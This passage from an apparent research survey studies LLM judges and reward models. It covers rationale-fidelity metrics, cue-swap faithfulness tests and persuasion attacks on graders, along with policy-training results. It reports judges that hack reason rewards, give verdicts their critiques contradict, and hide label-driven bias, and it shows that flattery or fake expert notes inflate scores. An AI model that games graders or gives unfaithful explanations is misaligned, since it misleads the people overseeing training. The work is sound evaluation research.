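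In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same decline with a more structured judge. Their judge first lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into criteria, applies them to both responses and gives a verdict. The team measured the judge's accuracy, the share of reference reasons it recovered, and spurious correctness.

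| Judge | Accuracy | Reference reasons recovered | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from worked examples | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| After further training on verdicts alone | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| After further training on verdicts and reasons | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Verdict-only training left accuracy almost unchanged while spurious correctness doubled. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen a slight improvement.

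The recovery rate of 79.6 per cent isn't comparable with the Qwen team's 37. A language model rewrote the HelpSteer3 annotations as differences and criteria, the format the judge uses, and another Qwen model had produced the judge's worked examples. This shared style may explain part of the high figure. The fall from 68.3 to 54.1 is more informative, because both judges write in the same format.

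A judge can also hack rewards for its reasons. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for the share of human arguments it recovered, it learned to write far too many arguments. After they switched to F1, the judge began to repeat the same argument late in a long run. *RIGHTDIFF* limits how many of the judge's reasons can count towards the reward. Without that limit, the average number of differences per comparison grew from 3.3 to 8.1.

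Human reasons are also expensive to collect. *EnGRICH* learns from 12,000 comparisons that have them and extends the lesson to 48,000 that don't. A helper model writes a list of key points for each comparison, and a second one marks whether the judge's critique matches, misses or misstates each point. With m matches, u omissions and e misstatements, the reward for the critique is

$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

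so a misstatement costs more than an omission. A critique with two matches, two omissions and one misstatement scores 0.5, and it would score 0.57 if it had simply left the misstated point out. With a 12-billion-parameter judge, unreliable critiques accompanied 17.1 per cent of correct verdicts. Without the critique reward, the figure was 25.8 per cent.

### What happened when these judges trained policies

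The Qwen team then used its judges to train policies with GRPO, in two runs that differed only in whether the judge had learned from verdicts alone or from verdicts and reasons. On Arena-Hard v2, where a model judge compares the policy's answers with those of another model, the starting policy scored 41.1 per cent in creative writing. Training with the verdict-only judge raised this to 62.0, and training with the judge trained on both raised it to 69.1. On hard prompts, the starting policy scored 12.6 and the two trained policies scored 19.1 and 21.2 respectively, with overlapping error ranges.

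Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative requests contain many implicit constraints, which a judge with weak reasons doesn't check. This is plausible, but the judge trained on reasons also gave more accurate verdicts, and that could explain the policy's gain whatever the critiques contained.

*EnGRICH* compares judges trained with several methods by using each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. The Qwen team's method brought no gain in this comparison.

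| How the judge learned | Following instructions (IFEval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2) | Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdicts alone | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Rationale consistency, the Qwen team's method | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Overlap with human critiques, Wang, Wang and colleagues' method | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| *EnGRICH* | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

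The judge trained for rationale consistency did slightly worse than the verdict-only judge on all three tests. It was at a disadvantage, because its method needs human reasons and so could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 comparisons. Even so, the result means the Qwen team's gain may depend on plentiful human explanations, a larger policy or both.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found a larger advantage in their own test. Policies trained by their judge beat those trained by a verdict-only judge in 52.3 per cent of comparisons and lost 39.4 per cent, averaged over four referee models. The lead was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as referee but under 6 with Kimi K2.5. The winning policy's answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result.

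Chen and colleagues used their judge, which was trained to write reasons, to select preferred and rejected answers for training a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy's score on Arena-Hard rose from 51.3 to 56.4. When Skywork, a conventional reward model that writes no reasons, selected the answers, the score rose to 55.1, only 1.3 points lower. They didn't train a policy with the verdict-only version of their own judge, which would have been the more direct test.

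### Critiques that contradict their own verdicts

Wang, Liu and colleagues also counted contradictions directly while testing other ways to combine the two rewards. One version added them, weighting the reasons at 0.8 and the verdict at 0.2. A judge can then earn up to 0.8 for good reasons followed by the wrong verdict, whereas multiplying the rewards would give it nothing.

| Reward used to train the judge | Critiques that contradict the verdict |
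|---|---|
| Reasons and verdict, added | 16.5% |
| Reasons only | 7.8% |
| Reasons and verdict, multiplied | 0.9% |

With the additive reward, about one critique in six contradicted the judge's own verdict. Yet this judge was slightly more accurate than the one trained with the multiplied reward, averaging 85.5 per cent over the two benchmarks against 84.6, so high accuracy doesn't rule out frequent contradictions. The researchers give no rate for an untrained judge or for one trained on verdicts alone, so the count is better evidence of the reward's effect than of how common contradictions are in ordinary use.

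Rationale consistency can't detect this fault, because it compares just the lists of reasons. Reversing only the verdict at the end of a critique would leave its score on this measure unchanged. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection to all measures based on reference reasons. A critique can be valid without matching the reference, or resemble it without supporting the verdict.

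They treat the critique as a *decision certificate*, an argument that should justify the verdict by itself. They grade it from 0 to 1 on three measures, without using human reasons. *Soundness* measures whether the responses support the critique's claims and whether its conclusions follow. A conclusion counts as no more reliable than the weakest claim it rests on. *Coverage* is the share of the important issues that the critique addresses, weighted by importance. *Decision support* measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

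For decision support, each criterion k has a weight ω_k and a value d_k between −1, if response B is much better, and 1, if response A is. The critique's verified claims limit each d_k to a range. If they establish nothing about a criterion, its value could be anywhere from −1 to 1. With v = 1 for a verdict in favour of A and v = −1 for B, the measure takes the case least favourable to the verdict:

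$$S_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{2}\Big(1+\min_{d}\; v\sum_k \omega_k d_k\Big)$$

The overall grade is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so it is zero if any score is zero.

Deliberately damaging a critique shows how the measures differ. Suppose reply A, about ibuprofen, warns of kidney risk and is clearer than its rival. Accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, and the critique's claims imply that A leads by 0.5 to 1 on each. The kidney risk is an issue three times as important as clarity, and human experts gave the same two reasons as the judge. If every claim is true and the models that check the claims make no mistakes, the formulas produce the following scores.

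| Version of the critique | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall grade | Rationale consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, verdict for A | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Same reasons, verdict reversed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kidney risk left out, verdict for A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.5 |

Only decision support changes when the verdict is reversed. Omitting the reason lowers coverage. It also lowers decision support, because greater clarity alone can't justify preferring A when the critique establishes nothing about accuracy. Soundness stays at 1 throughout because every remaining claim is true.

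These grades depend on several fallible models. One breaks the critique into claims, one checks them against the responses, and one lists the important issues. If the third model leaves out the kidney risk, a critique that also omits it can get full marks for coverage. Matching the critique against human experts' reasons avoids that error but treats the experts' list as complete.

The grades do seem to be useful for training. Sun and colleagues trained judges on pairs of critiques, including about 3,000 pairs in which both critiques reached the correct verdict but one justified it better. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 76.2 per cent on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5 for a judge trained on the same data with verdicts as the only signal. On a version of JudgeBench that requires the right verdict whichever response comes first, it scored 52.0 per cent, compared with 48.3.

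None of these measures can show that a critique is faithful. A judge that chose A for its length could still score well on every measure in the table by writing a true and complete critique about kidney risk.

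## Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

An experiment can come closer to establishing why the judge reached its verdict than matching its critique against human reasons, which can't establish this. The researcher leaves both answers unchanged, changes something that should make no difference, such as a label naming the author, and runs the judge again. If the verdict changes with random sampling turned off, the label is the likely cause. If the critique then credits only the winner's accuracy, the stated reasons are at best incomplete.

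Researchers first used this approach on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models often follow a hidden hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues introduced tests such as asking for the answer before the reasoning is complete.

### What happens when the labels swap

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They then added a *cue*, meaning information irrelevant to an answer's quality, such as labels dating the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950. They gave each pair to the judge twice, swapping the labels the second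 time.

The *verdict shift rate* (VSR) is supposed to be the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap. In practice the researchers calculate it as the difference between two selection rates:

$$\mathrm{VSR}=P(\text{first answer wins}\mid\text{new, old})-P(\text{first answer wins}\mid\text{old, new})$$

The *cue acknowledgment rate* (CAR) is the share of the judge's explanations that mention the label as a reason for the verdict.

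GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and in 42 pairs when it had the 1950 label. At least 30 verdicts therefore flipped, and more may have, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Both columns below produce these totals.

| How the judge treats a pair | Fewest possible flips | Most possible flips |
|---|---|---|
| Picks whichever answer has the 2025 label | 30 | 58 |
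| Picks whichever answer has the 1950 label | 0 | 28 |
| Picks the first answer both times | 42 | 14 |
| Picks the second answer both times | 28 | 0 |
| **Pairs whose verdict flips** | **30** | **86** |

In at least 30 pairs, GPT-4o preferred one answer on one run and the other on the next, although neither text had changed. Its explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, which can't account for both verdicts. None mentioned a date, so the CAR was zero.

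The CAR was also zero for every other label and for both judges. On the stories, the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 points and Gemini's by 4. On ELI5, a label crediting a human expert rather than an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points. Gemini's largest shift was 22 points, in favour of stories labelled "human" over those labelled "language model".

A date of 1950 is arguably relevant to a scientific explanation, and a careful human might also trust an older answer less. That could justify the shift, but a faithful explanation of the verdict would still have to mention the date.

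The prompt asks for the choice first and the reason second, so the reason can't have influenced the choice. A generative reward model typically writes its critique first, which limits what the result implies for reward models.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, keeps this format, tests six judges and adds labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On average, the labels shifted verdicts by 18 points on ELI5, where 10 per cent of explanations mentioned them, and by 23 points on the stories, where only 2 per cent did. Individual results varied widely.

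| Judge | Label | Task | Verdict shift (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Explanations | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Explanations | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Explanations | −3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Gender | Explanations | 2 | 0% |

Qwen3 often mentioned the author's ethnicity even though the label barely changed its verdicts overall. A mention is therefore weak evidence that the label mattered. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more generally that a model may repeat a hint while reasoning independently of it, or mention it only to reject it. Counting acknowledgments is also error-prone. In that study, human annotators judged only 36 per cent of the acknowledgments flagged by a smaller model to be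 genuine, compared with 80 per cent of those flagged by GPT-4o.

A large shift with no acknowledgment is more informative than a small one. A shift of a few points could be chance with only 100 pairs, and a shift near zero, as with gender, could come from flips that cancel out.

A judge that always gave the same verdict would pass all these tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a valid judge must also change its verdict when a small edit changes the quality it is supposed to measure. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran a similar test on 1,000 medical conversations. The researchers kept each answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the grading criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed in only 16.8 per cent of cases with Gemma's answers and 32.2 per cent with Llama's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some failures may come from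 poor rewording. Where the criterion was reversed properly, a judge that gave the same verdict can't have applied it correctly both times, even if its critique cites it.

### Making the judge write down its evidence first

If explanations written after the verdict are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to require evidence before the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their standard is *cue invariance*. For a ranking r, an explanation e, fixed texts X and cues C, it requires

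$$P(r\mid X,C)=P(r\mid X),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X,C]=\mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X]$$

where φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording fits a label. The ranking and the explanation must both stay the same, on average, when only the cues change. Tapwal and colleagues describe this as necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient.

In most of the experiments, the judge compared two paraphrases with the same content, so it had little reason to prefer either. One label attributed its summary to a language model, and the other attributed its summary to an older extraction program. The researchers ran each comparison with no labels, with the original labels, with the labels swapped, and with an official-sounding badge that carried no information. In a fifth condition, they showed the judge the swapped labels and then corrected them.

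The study compared three ways of judging. The baseline judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In a structured version, the judge was told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In *Proof-Before-Preference*, the judge wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, the notes were locked, and the judge then scored the summaries from the notes alone.

After the labels were corrected, baseline judges changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts, and structured judges changed 76 to 82 per cent. Judges using Proof-Before-Preference changed 5 to 22 per cent. The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more assertive. The ranges below cover the five judges.

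| Measure | Baseline | Structured criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the padded summary (points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echo the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Shift towards the assertive summary (points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echo the assertive tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

The structured judges did worse than the baseline. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency let the judge reward an assertive tone. The structured prompt still asks for the verdict before the explanation, so it mostly tests the effect of naming criteria and provides little evidence about reasoning before a verdict.

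Proof-Before-Preference looks much better, but with no labels it judged 82 to 94 per cent of the equivalent pairs to be ties, while the baseline judges declared almost no ties. A tie is the right answer for these pairs, but it also leaves fewer preferences for a label to change. The study reports no error ranges.

Its main measure of label influence on verdicts is also hard to interpret, because it gives the share of all movement that goes towards the favoured label. A judge that went from choosing one summary 50 per cent of the time to 51 per cent would score the maximum of 1.00. The baseline judges scored 1.00 with the original labels but about 0 with the labels swapped. A judge that favoured one label would have moved towards it in both conditions.

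### Deference to users, flattery and experts

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or please the person it is talking to. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025), eight models answered multiple-choice questions and then saw a conflicting answer from another model. In one version, the conflicting answer appeared as a user's message in the next turn of the conversation. In another, the model acted as a judge and saw both answers side by side.

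The models accepted the conflicting answer more often when it came from a user. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to accept it, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer, and casual remarks such as "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" swayed them more than formal critiques. Side-by-side judging therefore seems safer. A training pipeline would lose that protection if it let the policy argue with a critique and then had the judge rescore the answer.

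The answer itself can also contain persuasion. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write mathematical solutions with deliberate errors, then added flattery, claims of expert approval or one of five other kinds of persuasion. All 14 judges were susceptible. Detailed results cover four judges on six benchmarks each, for 24 cases. Flattery raised the average score in 16 of them, claims of expert approval in 18, appeals to the judge's own supposed past verdicts in 22, and pity in only 7.

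The increases were small. In one of the largest, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score rose from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. But GRPO can magnify a small difference, because it divides by the spread of the group's scores. If seven answers score 3.50 and an eighth scores 3.57 only because it flatters the judge, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as if it had scored 5. A label the developer attaches would normally be the same for every answer in the group, so its effect would largely cancel out. Persuasive sentences are a greater risk in training, since the policy can learn to write them.

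Letting a judge check the facts doesn't remove the problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that grade the work of software agents and can run code, query databases and inspect files. They added a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident conclusion. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had given without it. To reduce random variation, they took the majority verdict from three runs with the note and from three without.

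Across four judges and five datasets, adding a note overturned up to 40 per cent of correct verdicts. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as required, then failed the work anyway. Notes that asserted something had much more effect than notes that asked the judge to check something, and confident wording had more effect than hedged wording. Notes attributed to an expert swayed the judges most, and those attributed to an earlier language-model judge swayed them least. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length.

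Three models then compared each harmful flip with the judge's original run. They classed 75 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's flips and 67 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's as "over-trust", meaning that the judge investigated as before, stated the right conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. Opus 4.7 was one of the three classifiers, so it partly assessed its own failures. The other two judges, both open-weight, more often invented evidence or stopped investigating early. A reader can detect over-trust because the text still contains the right conclusion. Invented evidence is more misleading because it provides a coherent but false case for the verdict.

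The Claude judges flipped more often in runs where they investigated more. This doesn't show that investigating made them more deferential, because harder cases may both require more work and leave more room for doubt.

The researchers tested four safeguards on Sonnet 4.6:

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts that the note overturned | Wrong verdicts that the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
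| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass that audits failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The second column shows why ignoring all outside opinions would also have a downside. The note was true whenever the judge's first verdict was wrong, and about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation. The evidence checklist did little, while Proof-Before-Preference had strong results. The two tests used different judges and cues, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. It does suggest that requiring cited evidence doesn't always work.

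### When the verdict is settled inside the model

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) altered a judge's internal computation, which cue experiments leave unexamined. A language model computes each token by passing numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. The researchers ran a judge on one input, replaced the activations at a chosen layer with those from a contrasting run, and checked whether the verdict flipped. They repeated this at different layers to find the earliest one where the replacement reliably flipped the verdict.

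Across 41 open judges, the decision formed at a median depth of 58 per cent of the way through the network, but the verdict became directly readable from the activations only at about 91 per cent. In a model with 40 layers, these depths are roughly layer 23 and layer 36. When the judge scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, at 90 to 100 per cent of depth. These estimates are approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths on a small sample for each judge.

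Depth here refers to the model's layers. The judge's whole critique may already be in its context when it computes the verdict token, and the middle layers can use it. A flip at layer 23 therefore doesn't mean that the judge computed its verdict before it wrote its reasons.

The same study located some of the judges' biases. One was position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Switching off a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, reduced this bias by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for random heads. Removing the part of the activations that represents length removed the length bias. So position and length influence these verdicts through identifiable internal pathways, whether or not a critique mentions them.

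The activations can also contain better information than the verdict. On a benchmark where the answer that looks better is worse, the judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6 per cent of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6 per cent, or 68.6 per cent after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features. They don't claim that the judges used this information to reach their verdicts.

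Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gives evidence about when in its response a judge settles on a verdict. The judges check factual claims, and they write their reasoning before answering that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. In 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, the verdict token always had a probability of at least 0.99998. In 57 of these, the judge gave a one-sided verdict although the benchmark's label was "conflicting", and that option was never among the 20 most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the judge had already chosen in the prose and that the verdict token only records that choice. This is an observation of one model, and a stronger test would edit the prose and check whether the verdict changed to match.

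The evidence a judge writes down doesn't always determine its verdict. In another experiment, the judges listed the evidence on each side, then gave a verdict with the list available to them. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, and in 18 of them its list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts.

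It remains unclear at what point in the written explanation the verdict becomes fixed. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) found that the verdict a judge favours at its first token can differ from the one it gives after writing up to 500 tokens.

Studies of models in other roles give mixed evidence on whether stated reasons produce decisions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict from activations whether a model would use a software tool, sometimes before it wrote any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision changed the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for question answering, where models steered towards wrong answers sometimes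 gave reasoning with false premises or conclusions that didn't follow.

*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that choose whether to act, found that the decision instead became highly predictable late in the reasoning. It measured how well activations predict the decision, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 over the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about the same as for predictions from text alone, and reached 0.976 only at the end. Even a late rise may not mark the moment of decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the final answer was no more predictable than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but accuracy was 0.857 one token before. The activations may have held only the word that was about to appear.

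### How a critique can lead to the score and omit what shaped it

Xu's result suggests that the prose determines the verdict, while the cue experiments suggest that the stated reasons leave out a real cause. Both can be true, because a cue can affect what the judge writes. With a cue k, the formula for the judge's score s on answer y to prompt x becomes

$$q(s\mid x,y,k)=\sum_{c}q(c\mid x,y,k)\,q(s\mid x,y,c,k)$$

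The cue can change which critique c the judge writes, and it can also change the score the judge gives after writing that critique.

Suppose a judge writes its critique first and its verdict always follows the critique's conclusion. Out of 100 critiques, 72 favour the first answer when it is labelled 2025, but only 42 do when it is labelled 1950. The verdict shift rate is 30 points, as it was for GPT-4o, even though the verdict token is certain once the critique is written. Rewriting a critique's conclusion would change the verdict, so the critique does lead to the score. But if no critique mentions the date, a reader can't learn why the judge praised one answer's clarity in some runs and the other's in others.

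The over-trust in Brown and colleagues' study looks more like an effect at the second point. The judge's investigation and written conclusion stay much the same, but the expert's note changes the verdict that follows. The verdict then contradicts the written conclusion, whereas a cue that acts through the critique may leave no trace in the text.

An experiment could test whether labels affect the verdict directly or through the critique. It would take a critique the judge wrote under one set of labels, swap the labels, and have the judge finish from there. If the verdict still followed the critique, the labels must have acted through its words. If the verdict followed the swapped labels, the critique had little to do with it. Proof-Before-Preference limits the direct effect because the judge scores only from its locked notes. The labels can still influence those notes, since the judge sees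 the labels while choosing which passages to quote.

When training feeds the judge's critique to the policy, the policy may receive sound reasons that conflict with the score if a cue influences the judge after it writes the critique. If the cue influences the critique itself, the reasons and the score agree, but the judge might have given the opposite reasons for the same answer under a different label.

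## Policies trained on the score alone: what a better-reasoned judge changes

When training discards the critique, a judge's bad reasons can harm the policy only if they come with bad scores. A benchmark may miss those bad scores, because two judges can agree on a fixed set of answers and disagree on the answers a policy writes during training. Two studies trained policies on scores alone to test whether judges that reason better also train better policies.

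### Equal accuracy, different policies

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the company StepFun and Tsinghua University began with two open judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Both write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and their accuracy differs by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks.

Each judge trained a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with identical settings. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer that another model had written. The judge gave the policy only a score, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. An answer much longer than the fixed one also got −1.

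The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average score on tests of general requests, science, code and instruction following also kept improving, but with RRM-32B that average collapsed while the reward was still rising.

Lai and colleagues traced the difference to spurious correctness. They measure it as S, the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons don't match the reference reasons.

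| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

These figures come from Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote a reference explanation for each comparison, identified the deciding factors, and checked whether the judge's critique named them. Vagueness alone was enough for a critique to fail.

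This kind of judge does not always cause the collapse. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced RRM-32B, reports that judges of this type improved a policy on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, without access to the correct answers. In the same paper, RRM-32B was trained with a reward of +1 for choosing the right answer and −1 otherwise, so nothing in its training rewarded sound reasons.

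### Rewarding the judge for its reasons

Lai and colleagues next trained their own judges, two from Qwen3-8B and two from Qwen3-14B. In each pair, one judge earned a reward whenever its verdict was right. The other, the R-Align version, earned a reward only if its verdict was right and a checking model, GPT-OSS-120B, confirmed that its critique named the decisive factors.

Training the 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone raised its HelpSteer3 accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but also raised its spurious correctness from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. With the same training, the smaller judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 stayed at 72.9 per cent and its spurious correctness fell slightly. R-Align training lowered spurious correctness for both judges.

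Six judges then each trained the same policy as before. The table gives each judge's HelpSteer3 results and the policy's average over eight tests. The last two columns use the paper's individual scores to split that average by how the tests are graded. A program can check the answers in five tests, which cover mathematics, science, code and precise instructions. Language models grade the other three, which cover open-ended requests and conversation.

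| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Spurious correctness | Policy, all eight tests | Five checkable tests | Three open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy training | – | – | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, as released | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts alone | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, as released | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
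| Qwen3-14B, verdicts alone | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Policies trained with the R-Align judges scored higher than those trained with the verdict-only judges, by 2.1 points at the smaller size and 2.3 at the larger. The comparison at the smaller size is more informative, because the two judges' accuracy differs by at most 0.6 points on each of the three benchmarks. At the larger size, the R-Align judge is 3.9 points more accurate on RewardBench 2, which could explain its policy's lead.

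Every trained policy scored lower on the checkable tests than it had before training. The loss was smaller with the R-Align judges than with the verdict-only judges, but the only improvements over the starting policy were on tests graded by language models.

One result doesn't fit well with the explanation that a judge's spurious correctness determines policy quality. Verdict-only training raised the larger judge's spurious correctness by 7 points, but the resulting policy scored 59.4, slightly higher than the 59.1 for the policy trained with the untrained judge. The paper gives no error ranges for these averages, so a difference this small may be noise.

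### How much weight the correlations can carry

The strongest numbers in the study are correlations. Lai and colleagues combine accuracy and reasons into a *fidelity score*, the share of all comparisons in which the judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right:

$$\text{fidelity}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-S)$$

For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, this is 0.747 × 0.41, or 30.6 per cent. Across seven judges (the six in the table and RRM-32B), the fidelity score correlated at 0.947 with the average score of the trained policy, while accuracy correlated at only 0.366. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were 0.924 and 0.963 for fidelity and 0.382 and 0.220 for accuracy.

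With only seven judges, a conventional 95 per cent interval around 0.366 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. Six of the seven are versions of just two models, so they aren't independent.

The low correlation for accuracy depends heavily on RRM-32B, a judge that had middling accuracy and trained the worst policy. Without it, the published figures for HelpSteer3 give a correlation of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation for accuracy rises to about 0.65, while the correlation for fidelity falls to 0.81 and 0.93. Fidelity is still the better predictor on all three, but by a much smaller margin.

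Another weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the reference reasons. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of human annotators. For the other benchmarks, it was given the right verdict and asked to justify it. It also marked the critiques. Its own spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 5.6 per cent, the lowest of any judge tested, and agreement with itself may explain part of that.

Lai and colleagues compared the marking with human judgement on 53 critiques by Qwen3-14B and got an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also argue that strong models don't often miss the reference reasons, as they would if several sets of reasons were equally valid. GPT-5 with reasoning had a spurious correctness of 11.7 per cent on HelpSteer3. This is reasonable evidence that the reference reasons aren't arbitrary.

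A judge's general ability could also explain why judges that reason better train better policies. A more capable model may both give sounder reasons and score unfamiliar answers better, without the reasons causing the better scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that larger reward models trained stronger policies. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push the policy towards longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

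Other evidence suggests that ability is not the whole explanation. RRM-32B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-14B, yet the policy trained with it collapsed. In *QUBRIC* (2026), policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a Claude Sonnet model were of comparable quality when all three judges applied the same written criteria. The two smaller judges in *R-Align* started from the same model, so they began with the same ability.

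The R-Align judge, however, learned from explanations by Gemini 3 Pro and checks by GPT-OSS-120B, while the verdict-only judge saw only which answer was better. The policy's gain might therefore come from the stronger models' knowledge, passed on through the judge's reasons.

There is also an explanation that doesn't involve reasons at all. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy depends on how a reward model ranks answers and ignores how far apart it scores them. They prove that if a reward model gives nearly the same reward to every answer the policy is likely to write, training is slow however accurate the ranking. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

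$$\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$$

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a probability p of winning, the variance is 4p(1−p). It equals 1 if the policy wins half its comparisons and 0.19 if it wins one in twenty, so a judge that nearly always prefers the fixed answer may be a slow teacher. This could account for some of the small differences between the six policies. It can't explain the collapse under RRM-32B, where the reward rose and quality fell.

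### Judges that learn from the same teacher

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) controls better for what each judge has learned. Its reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, produced about 164,000 training examples by scoring answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models then learned to imitate this judge in one of two ways.

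Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning and then its score, a process called *distillation*. They then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that shrinks as the predicted score ŝ moves away from the reference score s:

$$r=1-\frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

A judge that is three points off gets 0.89. This second stage mainly trained the judges not to produce malformed output, so most of their judging ability came from distillation.

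Each judge's scores were used as the reward to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, starting from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The reference judge, which had been used to train the other judges but not to reward the policies, then graded the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

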